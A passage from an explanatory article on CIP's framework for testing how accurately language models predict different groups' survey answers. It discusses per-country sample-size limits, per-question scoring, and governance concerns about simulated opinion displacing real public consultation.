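CIP wants to know whether models predict accurately, whether their predictions adjust to more information about a group, and whether they are equally accurate for different groups. It also plans to find out which kinds of question they are most accurate on, and whether they can predict how a group's choices change after its members discuss an issue.

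This is a better check than those in *PERSONA* or Karagöz's study because it compares predictions with answers from the groups' own members. A model that made everyone in a group agree would score badly on questions that divide the group. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, says in a post on the project's early evaluations that the results should also show which communities models misrepresent.

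The small number of people surveyed in each country limits how much the test can show. A survey of 1,000 people in more than 50 countries has fewer than 20 people per country on average. If a country is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, the split in a sample of 20 will typically be off by 11 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction for the country would look wrong by that much. Combining several surveys would help only where they asked the same question.

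The test also scores one question at a time, so it can't show whether simulated answers to different questions are related in the way people's answers are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examines this. Predicting survey answers about AI is a different task from predicting how people will rate a chatbot's replies.

CIP introduced the framework in 2025 and reports deploying it on Weval, its platform for evaluating models. Hadfield presented it to public opinion researchers at a webinar in February 2026. CIP has promised a leaderboard of models, but its posts about the framework give no scores, so they don't yet show when simulation is accurate enough.

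Scores alone wouldn't settle when using simulated opinion is acceptable. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that institutions have no shared standard for "representative enough", and that the framework does not address whether they should use simulated opinion at all. A prediction that is typically 8 points off might be good enough for choosing which of ten draft policies to show to a real panel, but useless for deciding between two policies that the public supports almost equally.

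eWEEK also warns that officials with tight budgets may gradually replace consultation with simulation because it is convenient. It proposes that communities should be able to see, challenge and correct how models represent them, and that simulated opinion should never replace consultation required by law. These rules would give people some control over what a simulation says about them. They would also require officials to contact the people whom the simulation was supposed to save them from asking.
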